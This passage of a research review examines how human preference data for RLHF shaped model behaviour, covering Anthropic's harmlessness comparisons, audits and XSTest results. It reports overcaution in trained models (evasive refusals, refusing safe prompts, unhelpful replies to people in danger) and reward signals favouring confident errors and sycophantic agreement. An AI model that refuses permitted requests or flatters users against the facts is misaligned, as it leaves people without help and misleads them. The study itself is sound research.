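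The paper appears to have received no published reply as of October 2026, but it addresses some likely objections. One is that raters were merely inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that those who remained judged clear-cut prompts sensibly. This makes general carelessness less likely, but a person can pass several checks and still skim one prompt out of 150. Another objection is that models trained with RLHF work well in practice. The researchers suggest that the artifacts may be harmless in typical use, or that human evaluations of the finished models may contain the same artifacts. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would produce a better reward model.

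## Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and the preference for evasive refusals

Rating instructions can shape preference data by leaving a criterion out. When Anthropic collected its harmlessness comparisons in 2022, it asked raters only which of two replies was more harmful. The models it trained on these comparisons tended to shut down sensitive conversations, and Anthropic later concluded that its raters had rewarded evasiveness. The raters seem to have mostly answered the question they were asked, so the main gap is between that question and the kind of assistant Anthropic wanted.

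### The harmlessness task

For the harmlessness comparisons, Bai and colleagues had raters red-team the model, which meant trying to provoke harmful replies such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery. After a rater picked the more harmful of two replies, the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For training, Anthropic treated the reply the rater had not picked as the preferred one.

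Conversations on the helpfulness task continued from the better reply, so they tended to improve, while red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues wanted raters to be able to fully trick and exploit the model, which suited Anthropic's other research on harmful behaviour. But they already suspected that letting red-teaming conversations get worse had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let conversations improve instead.

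Raters also marked how strong each preference was. Anthropic left out comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

Anthropic collected most of its harmlessness data in the first stage, which produced similar numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The second stage added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, and the third added only helpfulness comparisons, 22,000 of them. The totals are about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons therefore involve replies from the project's first model, which Anthropic had not yet trained on human preferences.

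The raters may also have had less guidance. Besides its core group, Anthropic used a larger pool of occasional workers, mainly for red-teaming. These workers probably missed the chat-channel discussions of difficult cases.

### How a flat refusal wins

In an invented example, a rater asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. The model could reply in three ways:

- A suggests ways to guess the password;
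- B says "I can't answer that";
- C explains that reading someone's email without permission is an invasion of privacy and probably illegal, and offers help with settling the dispute behind the request.

A rater who compares A with either B or C prefers the other reply because A is more harmful. Suppose B and C each beat A 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives B and C the same score, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 points above A. These comparisons give no evidence that C is a better reply than B.

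Only a direct comparison of B and C could do that, and a question about harm does not favour C, because B contains nothing anyone could misuse, while C at least discusses the subject. Raters who see almost no difference in harm will mark the weakest preference, and Anthropic will discard the comparison. If 60% of the remaining raters call C more harmful, the log-odds in favour of B are 0.41. A rater who thinks C is much the better reply cannot record that opinion.

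Thoughtful replies also become rarer as the conversation goes on. Once the rater has picked A, the model has already started to help with the break-in, and both of its next replies may well keep helping. The comparisons mostly showed the models what to avoid, and Bai and colleagues write that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful query might look like.

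The decision to have raters pick the worse reply matters mainly because it determines how the conversation continues. When there are only two replies, calling one more harmful is logically the same as calling the other less harmful, so a consistent rater would produce the same record either way. Asking for the less harmful reply would have kept more conversations on a better course, but B would still have been at no risk of losing to C.

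### What the trained models learned

Earlier in the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues compared the reward model's scores for a trained model's replies with its scores for the replies that raters had judged. On red-teaming prompts, the trained model's replies scored near the top of the range, where there were few human judgements to learn from. On helpfulness prompts, they scored well within the range. The researchers concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and probably not far enough on helpfulness.

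Anthropic's researchers think refusal is easier to learn. Once a model recognises a harmful request, a stock sentence is probably enough for a very good score. Collecting more comparisons would not help much if raters already treat refusal as the least harmful reply. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it.

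Another result suggests that the harmlessness comparisons taught reward models more than how to recognise dangerous content. Reward models trained on only one of the two datasets, helpfulness or harmlessness, did much worse than chance at predicting raters' choices in the other. This is unsurprising for the model trained on helpfulness, since the more harmful reply to a harmful request is often the one that gives the user what they asked for. But a model that had learned only to recognise dangerous content would have little basis for choosing between two replies to an ordinary request, and should be right about half the time. The model trained on harmlessness did much worse, which suggests that it had learned to favour something that makes ordinary replies less helpful, perhaps a tendency to decline or to say very little. Bai and colleagues did not test which features were responsible.

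They made the model less evasive by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the final stage of training, but some evasiveness remained. For each of a set of sensitive questions, they generated 17 replies and published the one with the median reward model score. When a user asked why their aunt tied them to a radiator, the model replied that it did not understand the question. It gave much the same reply to a user who asked what to do if they no longer wanted to live. But it urged a user whose husband hit them to leave and to contact a shelter or the police.

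Most people would call the first two replies harmful, because they leave someone in danger without help. Anthropic had not defined "harmful", so raters were free to count this against a reply. However, they had little reason to think of it, because they were playing attackers and knew that nobody in the conversation needed help.

Bai and colleagues planned to collect new data in which raters would choose the best possible reply to a harmful request. In early attempts at a similar task, raters sometimes found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply while also trying to provoke a harmful one, and this often led to errors in the data. The researchers concluded that they needed clearer instructions. Some raters apparently could not apply the instruction, which is a different problem from following one that is too narrow.

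### Anthropic's later diagnosis

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in the introduction to *Constitutional AI* that their earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after an objectionable question it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to raters, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful messages.

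Bai and colleagues seem to blame the raters here, but later in the paper they put more of the responsibility on the instructions. They write that Anthropic had "simply asked workers to choose the more harmless response", which likely produced a lot of data favouring evasiveness. A footnote adds that asking for the *more harmful* reply may also have been a cause. These accounts are hard to reconcile, since the earlier paper says that raters on the red-teaming task picked the more harmful reply. The main text may be describing how Anthropic compared finished models, but in both accounts Anthropic asked raters only about harm.

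The paper also describes evasive replies as "completely harmless". It criticizes them for making a model less transparent and less helpful, but accepts that evasiveness could be a virtue in some settings. On this account, the raters judged harm correctly by Anthropic's own understanding of the word, but Anthropic also wanted transparency and helpfulness.

This diagnosis is plausible, but neither paper reports how often raters chose an evasive reply over a thoughtful one. The researchers inferred the cause from their models' behaviour and the design of the task. A model's behaviour is an uncertain guide to what raters preferred, because training can exaggerate a habit that the data only slightly favours. In *Constitutional AI*, for example, the new models learned about harm from labels written by another language model, and when trained for too long they added stock phrases such as "you are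 valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-teaming prompts. Since these phrases appeared without any human harmlessness ratings, the earlier models' stock advice about therapy does not prove that raters liked such advice.

### The changed instruction

For the tests in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told raters that when two replies were similarly harmless, they should choose the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful one over the more evasive one. This gives harmlessness almost strict priority, with thoughtfulness as a tie-breaker. But "similarly" is imprecise, so raters who treat a small difference in harm as a tie can choose a thoughtful reply that is slightly more harmful.

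Anthropic used these tests to compare a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The second model had a large lead on harmlessness in the earlier paper, but a much smaller one under the new instruction. Bai and colleagues suspect that penalising evasiveness lowered the second model's score and raised the first model's.

A small change in wording could well have such an effect. Anthropic reports its results as Elo scores, a system best known from chess, in which a lead of D points corresponds to

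$$\text{share of wins} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Suppose the second model flatly refuses 100 red-teaming requests, while the helpfulness-only model gives harmful replies to 60 and harmless, thoughtful replies to the other 40. If raters consider only harm, they prefer the refusal in the first 60 cases and split evenly in the rest, so the refusing model wins 80% of the time and leads by 241 points. If raters break ties in favour of thoughtfulness, the refusing model wins only the first 60 cases, and its lead falls to 70 points for the same replies.

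Anthropic changed more than the instruction between the two papers. Earlier tests mostly used workers from Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but the new ones used workers from the data company Surge AI, who may have disliked evasive replies even without the new instruction. The underlying language models had also improved, and Anthropic had dropped a preliminary training step. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. Randomly assigning raters to the old or the new instruction would have isolated the effect of the wording.

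Another result in the paper supports Anthropic's explanation without relying on a comparison with the earlier tests. The harmlessness Elo score of the model trained for both qualities began to fall late in training, but by a separate measure the model became steadily less harmful. For that measure, the researchers trained a language model to predict how harmful a rater would find a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to 256 replies to each of 64 red-teaming prompts. The helpfulness-only model did worse on both measures.

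The contrast would appear if the model was becoming safer but more evasive and raters were marking it down for evasiveness. A change of workforce between the two papers cannot explain it, because raters judged the early and late versions in the same set of tests. But the contrast does not show that the instruction was responsible, because raters who disliked evasion without being told to would produce the same pattern. Bai and colleagues also warn that the 0-to-4 scores may be poorly calibrated, since workers may use the scale differently from one another.

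Anthropic did not use the new instruction to collect training data. The models trained on human harmlessness ratings still used the old comparisons, so the experiment cannot show whether raters with better instructions would have produced a less evasive assistant. For its new models, Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness ratings with 182,831 comparisons labelled by a language model, which followed principles drawn at random from a list of 16. Under one principle, the labelling model had to pick the less harmful reply, choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

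According to the paper, the resulting assistant was virtually never evasive. This gives some support to the idea that the question matters, since this principle covers more than harm. But the labelling model had also replaced the human raters, and it had better replies to choose from. Anthropic had first trained the assistant on replies that a model had criticised and revised, and these were rarely evasive, so replies like Reply C were now a common option.

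### The audit of the preferred replies

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined the harmlessness comparisons directly. They read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then hand-labelled a random 10% (roughly 4,200) of the 42,000 preferred "harmless" conversations.

They called a reply acceptable if the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Only 11.8% of cases met this standard. Another 44.5% were unhelpful because the model failed in some way, such as by producing nonsense, repeating the question or not understanding it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, for example because they gave explicit answers to red-teaming requests or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups.

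These shares complicate the claim that raters preferred refusals. This scheme counts both clear refusals and thoughtful explanations as acceptable, so together they make up at most 11.8% of the preferred replies. Some of the unhelpful replies would look evasive to a user, but many were breakdowns, which makes sense if most of the comparisons came from an early and fairly weak model. Raters who passed over a toxic reply often ended up "preferring" a confused one, which Chehbouni and colleagues call understandable.

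The labels are somewhat uncertain. The paper's own researchers assigned them, and each conversation received only one label. When the team labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, and with these categories 0.50 means that about 70% of the labels matched. The size of each category hardly changed, so the overall percentages are more reliable than any single label. The report of this check contains a small mistake, as the counts for one round add up to 413 instead of 400.

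A more important limitation is that the audit covered only the preferred reply. A harmful reply can be the correct choice if the other one is worse. Chehbouni and colleagues believe this happened in about 43% of cases, where they argue that raters chose between a harmful reply and a less harmful one. They call this an "illusion of choice". But raters may also have sometimes misjudged which reply was worse, and the percentages alone do not rule that out.

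The audit also found that raters had very different ideas of a harmful conversation. Some asked about bestiality or violent crime, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten groups and labelled one "irrelevant" because its questions would not lead a model to say anything harmful. When both replies to such a question are harmless, asking which is more harmful makes little sense. Dropping the weakest preferences should have removed some of these comparisons, but any that remain may teach a model to treat innocent questions as dangerous.

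### A second look at both replies

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair four times and recorded whether it agreed with the original raters. Of the 2,307 pairs in the harmlessness test set, GPT-4 agreed with the raters at least three times out of four on 799 and disagreed at least three times on 485. Another 903 pairs went into a "toxic" category, 116 were too close to call, and 4 contained an empty reply.

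The toxic pairs are some evidence that raters often had no good option. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to make no choice if *both* replies were toxic or harmful. If the category follows that prompt, neither reply was harmless in 39% of pairs, which is close to the audit's figure of 43.7% for harmful preferred replies. But the paper's main text defines the category as pairs in which the preferred reply is toxic, and under that definition the result doesn't show whether the rejected reply was also harmful. In one of the helpfulness test sets, only 18 of 2,341 pairs were in this category.

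The 485 disagreements are harder to interpret. Leaving aside pairs without a clear verdict, GPT-4 agreed with raters 62% of the time on harmlessness and 76% of the time on that helpfulness set. The lower agreement on harmlessness may reflect different instructions rather than careless raters. The prompt told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while Anthropic had asked raters only about harm. If a rater correctly rejected a slightly risky but informative reply in favor of a confused one, GPT-4 could reasonably disagree. Replacing the raters' labels with GPT-4's would then change the question as well as correct mistakes.

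Neither study measured how often raters made mistakes, which would require showing both replies to careful judges and asking them Anthropic's original question. Bai and colleagues found 63% agreement between raters and Anthropic's own researchers, but that figure combines the two tasks. The evidence therefore fits the view that raters mostly followed their instructions, though they may still have made a fair number of errors.

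### Exaggerated refusals in newly trained models

Chehbouni and colleagues also tested what models learn from the dataset. They took three older models with little safety training and trained each on the helpfulness comparisons alone, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version. The training method was direct preference optimization, which uses preference data without a separate reward model. They then tested the models on XSTest, a collection of unsafe prompts and of safe ones that a cautious model might wrongly refuse.

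| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
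| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% |

Adding the harmlessness comparisons raised refusal rates sharply in every case. The models did learn to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones, since they refused the unsafe ones about two to three times as often. But they refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts, which the helpfulness-only models almost never refused.

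The researchers identified refusals crudely, by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the figures include replies in which a model apologises for not understanding. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of outputs from GPT-2 Large after training on the full dataset, and in 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. Chehbouni and colleagues think the model was probably copying the many preferred replies in which Anthropic's early model had failed to understand. If so, raters who were only trying to avoid the worse reply also taught later models to sound confused.

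Some refusals seem to come from the training prompts rather than from raters' choices between replies. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" are more common in the helpfulness prompts. The researchers also put 50 identity terms into prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". A model can learn such an association because attackers mention some groups more often, even if every rater correctly identifies the more harmful reply.

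The filtered dataset, meant to test this idea, left out every prompt that contained one of the 50 terms. Refusals of safe prompts fell in two of the three models and rose slightly in the third. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell in all three, and filtering also shrank the dataset, so the association with identity terms probably explains only part of the problem.

By the time of the audit, more than 1,000 papers had cited Anthropic's work and developers had trained more than 200 models on the dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed 100 of the most relevant papers. Half of them mentioned a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness and treated it as a necessary result of making models safe, although Bai and colleagues had traced part of the tension to their own data collection. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the two aims are not inherently opposed, while Bai and colleagues expect some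 real tension to remain. These views are closer than they seem because the aims conflict only on some requests. An assistant cannot both give and withhold instructions for a crime, but refusing a safe question because it mentions a particular group makes the assistant less helpful without preventing harm.

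## Confident wording and factual accuracy

Anthropic's helpfulness task asked raters to reward honesty as well as helpfulness, but they still often preferred replies with dead links. Its harmlessness task asked only about harm. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on the raters' choices and tested it on an older set of reply pairs that Anthropic had built to assess helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model picked the better reply in 86% of pairs, compared with an average human score of 75% that another research group had reported. It was notably confident in three of its mistakes, each time favouring a well-written reply with subtle errors over one that admitted ignorance.

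In the worst of the three, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better reply apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. The other claims to have searched Google already, cites a government website and explains the Electoral College in a fluent paragraph. It says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 to win, but the correct numbers are 538 and 270. It also leaves out senators when explaining how many electors each state gets. A reader who vaguely remembers the number 270 could easily find this convincing.

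Anthropic's instructions do not make clear which reply in this pair is better. A rule that put truth first would favour the admission of ignorance, but Anthropic treated honesty as part of helpfulness, and a reply that only sends the user to Google is not much help. The choice also came from the reward model, not a rater. Bai and colleagues point out that the model was trained only on machine-written replies, so the misleading reply, which Anthropic's researchers wrote, may have been unlike anything in the training data. However, training on the raters' choices improved larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so the choices probably did not reward falsehood in general.

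### Factual errors and overall scores

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different faults affect the overall score people give an answer. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference answers from existing datasets.

One group of raters marked whether each answer had any of ten faults:

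- harmful or offensive content;
- bad grammar or spelling;
- going beyond what a chatbot can do, such as offering to make a phone call;
- repetition;
- refusing a reasonable request;
- ignoring a required format or length;
- irrelevance;
- factual error;
- misrepresenting information in the request;
- self-contradiction.

A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, without seeing this list. Hosking and colleagues then used a Lasso regression to predict these scores from the faults. Each weight shows how far the score is expected to fall when the fault is present, and the method sets a weight to zero if the fault adds too little to the prediction. Six of the ten faults received a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. Leaving out any one fault and refitting changed little.

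Refusal did not come first because it was common. On average, raters marked factual errors in about 6% of answers and refusals in about 2%. The Lasso also works against rare faults, because it includes a penalty that shrinks every weight. In its usual form, and if the faults are unrelated to one another, the penalty lowers a weight by

$$\frac{\alpha}{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the share of answers with the fault and α sets the strength of the penalty. Hosking and colleagues used α = 0.01, which takes about 0.2 points off the weight for factual errors and 0.5 points off the weight for refusal. Refusal still had the larger weight.

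The penalty matters much more for harmful content, which raters found in only about 0.3% of answers, or two or three of the 900. Harmful content would have to lower the score by about 3.6 points to receive any weight, and the largest possible drop on the 1 to 5 scale is 4. The experiment therefore cannot show how raters weigh harm against truth or helpfulness. Hosking and colleagues expect that harm would normally affect scores, and note that their prompts rarely produced it.

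Raters were told to apply whatever criteria they thought important, imagining that they had sent the prompt themselves and asking how happy they would be with the answer. They were not told to put truth first, so the low weight they gave factual errors does not show that they broke a rule.

The people giving overall scores probably also missed many of the factual errors. A refusal is obvious, but finding a false statement can require a search. Even the group that was looking for faults agreed much less on factual errors than on refusals, with scores of 0.64 and 0.94 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

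### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions on how to write. One asked for a cautious, defensive and uncertain tone, another for an authoritative and persuasive tone, a third for simple language, and a fourth for complex language. A fifth set of answers had no added instruction. The experiment used the original four models plus Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Separate groups of raters judged the 1,500 answers for faults, for overall quality, and for assertiveness and complexity.

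The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves and used their own judgements as expert labels. The table compares how often raters and experts found two of the faults, excluding answers that raters marked as refusals.

| Requested tone | Factual errors found by raters | Factual errors found by experts | Request misrepresented, raters | Request misrepresented, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
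| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Raters missed many factual errors whatever the tone of the answer. They found the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, the reverse of what experts found. Hosking and colleagues think cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

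Complex language did not have the same effect as confident wording. Raters marked factual errors at about the same rate in simple answers (5.1%) and complex ones (4.4%), while experts found them in 25.0% and 18.6%, respectively.

The expert figures come from small samples. The percentages for factual errors match 6 of 48 cautious answers, 12 of 59 with no added instruction and 14 of 57 assertive ones, so the apparent rise in real errors could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the difference between raters and experts, which grows from 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones. However, the experts had designed the study expecting assertiveness to mislead people, and may have checked confident claims more closely. Hosking and colleagues accept that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

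These raters were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, so the errors they missed look more like a failure to follow instructions than anything in the first experiment does. But they had little time. They received £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to look for seven faults in each of two answers. The people who gave overall scores received half as much per pair, which implies less than a minute and a half.

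Raters also had trouble separating one fault from another. To check attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though the prompt does not affect whether a statement is true. Their low opinion of the whole answer may have influenced their other judgements. A confident tone could have the opposite effect, making a good first impression that leads raters to check less carefully for errors.

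### Why missed errors are not the same as indifference

Across the answers in the second experiment, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Assertiveness and quality could therefore each statistically account for about 46% of the variation in the other. Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether assertiveness leads people to rate answers highly or whether people find good answers more assertive.

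The rating form labelled the criterion "Persuasiveness", and raters scored how assertive and persuasive each answer was. People may well find a thorough and accurate answer more persuasive than a poor one written in the same tone, so the correlation could partly be between two measures of quality.

Deliberately changing the tone of answers should help establish the direction of causation. Answers written under the cautious instruction had the lowest quality scores, and those written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than those with no instruction. But the cautious instruction told models to write as if they did not know the topic, so it changed the content as well as the tone. The share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it did not know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater would have good reason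 to prefer the confident recipe for its content, regardless of its tone.

Assertiveness is not essential to a high score. The commercial model Command 52B was less assertive than Llama 2 at similar levels of quality. Hosking and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that RLHF had made Llama 2 more assertive than its quality justified, though the two models also differed in other ways.

The stronger result is that raters overlook errors in assertive answers. If the expert-labelled sample is representative, raters caught at most 9% of the factual errors in these answers (2.2% found by raters against 24.6% by experts). If people choosing between answers noticed no more than that, they would pick a true answer over a more appealing false one at most 9% of the time, even if they always put truth first. That is well below the 40% in the earlier hypothetical. Missed errors alone could therefore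 make raters look as if they cared very little about accuracy.

Raters might still accept some errors knowingly. The raters who marked faults also gave overall scores, and these correlated with nearly every fault more strongly than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that people would take errors more seriously after looking for them. But because the same people supplied both the fault labels and the scores, someone who disliked an answer for another reason might give it a low score and also suspect it of errors, which would strengthen the correlation without any priming. Marking the real errors for all raters would be a better test.

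### Whether raters dislike hedging

A simpler way to isolate tone is to look for particular phrases in existing preference data. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets, including Anthropic's, for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and strong expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strong expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

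In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain texts about 9% more often than emphatic ones. So they seem to have mildly disliked hedging without favoring emphatic certainty. One of the datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so its labels may not all come from human raters.

An assistant's plainly stated answer may sound confident enough for people to trust it, even when it is false. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of replies to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it was emphatic. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

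Some dislike of hedges may also be reasonable, because models' hedged answers tend to be wrong more often. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. A rater who can't check the facts and picks the unhedged answer will therefore often pick the more accurate one. But hedging is only a weak clue to errors, since 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Zhou and colleagues did not count accurate and inaccurate texts separately, so their results don't show how much of the dislike was about tone and how much about errors.

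Reward models show a much stronger bias than these human choices. Zhou and colleagues tested one trained on the same datasets, using openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capitals. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these were Bradley-Terry scores, people would choose the plain statement over the hedged one 99.7% of the time, but the difference in the data is small. The mismatch may be partly because the model was scoring odd fragments.

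Other models show the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added expressions of uncertainty to otherwise identical answers and found that reward models tended to prefer the direct version, even when the answer was wrong. A review, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), describes similar findings for a reward model and for a language model trained directly on preferences. Preference training therefore probably discourages hedging, but these studies are poor evidence of how strongly raters dislike it.

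One recent result may contradict Zhou and colleagues. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) used prompts that encourage a model to reflect on how sure it is and word its answer accordingly. They measured how sure the model was by sampling more answers to the same question and checking how often those answers supported each claim. Human judges preferred the reworded answers 83% of the time. However, the abstract describes the competing answers as the models' original ones, while the introduction describes them as answers to a simple prompt for expressing uncertainty. If the introduction is right, the judges were comparing two kinds of hedging, and the result does not contradict Zhou and colleagues. It would instead suggest that people like hedges that fit the situation, which OpenAI also seems to have wanted when it told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility.

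Well-placed hedges change what people accept. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI system's incorrect turns when it did not hedge, but only 34% when researchers added hedges to those turns. Acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct turns, and acceptance did not differ significantly from acceptance without hedges.

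The study does not show that raters would reward hedging, because its participants were deciding whether to accept an answer, not which of two answers was better. It does suggest why raters might struggle to reward the right hedges, since judging whether a hedge is well placed requires knowing how likely the answer is to be wrong. In a game version of the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people received feedback after every question and learned to rely on a well-calibrated assistant almost perfectly. Raters who never find out which answer was true have no chance to learn this.

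### Citations as a sign of accuracy

Like a confident tone, a citation can make an answer look reliable to someone who does not check it. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between search-enabled models and found a coefficient of 0.209 for the number of citations. In a Bradley-Terry model, this means that an answer with a one-unit lead on the scale used would win about 55% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. *SciArena* (2025) reports that the *Search Arena* users favoured more citations even when the sources did not support the claims. This resembles the dead links, except that assistants with search can now cite real pages.

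Researchers judging answers in their own field may behave differently. *SciArena* collected choices between answers to scientific questions and found a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these choices, made by 102 researchers who could open the cited sources. The reanalysis controlled for the length of each answer and how much of its content was missing from the other answer.

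When an answer's lead in citation diversity grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in its lead in number of citations lowered its chance by 3.5 points. Diversity measures how evenly the citations are spread over different sources. Citing four papers twice each gives the same diversity as citing them once each, so the second result may mean that researchers dislike repeated citations, not that they want fewer sources.

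Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second dataset of 169 choices by people who had PhDs or were studying for them. These raters also penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. Such mismatches are visible in the answer itself, so the penalty is only modest evidence that raters checked whether the sources supported the claims. The results could differ from those of *Search Arena* because of the raters' expertise, their access to sources or the kinds of question they asked, and comparing the studies cannot separate these causes.

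### Helping raters check facts

If raters miss errors because checking is hard, better tools should help. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that its automated fact-checker agreed with the known correct choice between long factual answers more often than human raters did.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied how an AI fact-checker could assist human raters instead of replacing them. Raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's assistant, were accurate. On 1,918 sentences, unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI fact-checker 87.7%. But raters did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, so Jain and colleagues tested different forms of help on those.

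Showing raters search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Most other forms of help made no significant difference overall. When raters also saw the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 85% of the time if the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters if it was wrong. With evidence alone, they did better than unassisted raters when the verdict was correct and no worse when it was wrong. A fact-checker's confident explanation can evidently mislead raters much as a confident answer can.

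When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, the evidence no longer helped on the harder sentences. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working alone. Their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attribute this rise to practice, but raters also slowed from 25.2 sentences an hour in the first round to 13.0, so the extra time may explain part of it.

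## Agreement with the user and truthfulness

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. This is harder to test than a preference for confident wording, because agreeing is often truthful. If a user writes that whales are mammals, raters who put truth first and raters who like agreement will choose the same reply. A preference for agreement conflicts with an instruction to put truth first only when the user's claim is wrong or unsupported. Agreeing when the facts or the situation warrant correction is known as sycophancy.

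Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs in which one reply agrees with the user and the other disagrees, and the user is right in 800 of them. Raters who always put truth first would choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time, and someone who saw only that total might conclude that they prefer agreement. Raters who always chose agreement would reach 100%. The two groups would differ only on the 200 pairs in which the user is wrong.

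Many claims are also hard to judge as right or wrong. For example, a user who says their sister is being unfair may or may not be right, and a truthful reply can sympathise without taking sides.

### The weight of matching beliefs in Anthropic's data

The idea that preference data reward sycophancy owes much to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each of 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons on 24 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, humor and concision, allowing for ties. Two of the features concern agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, one for those the user stated and one for those the user implied. The estimated weights of these two were hard to separate, so they reported a combined effect, which is presumably why their main text counts 23 features.

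They then fitted a weighted sum of the features to the raters' choices. It predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though assertive wording was more predictive in some checks. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

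These effects hold "all else equal", which limits what they show about priorities. The weight on matching a user's beliefs applies to a choice between two replies that GPT-4 labeled equally truthful. A rater who strictly put truthfulness first could still choose the more agreeable one.

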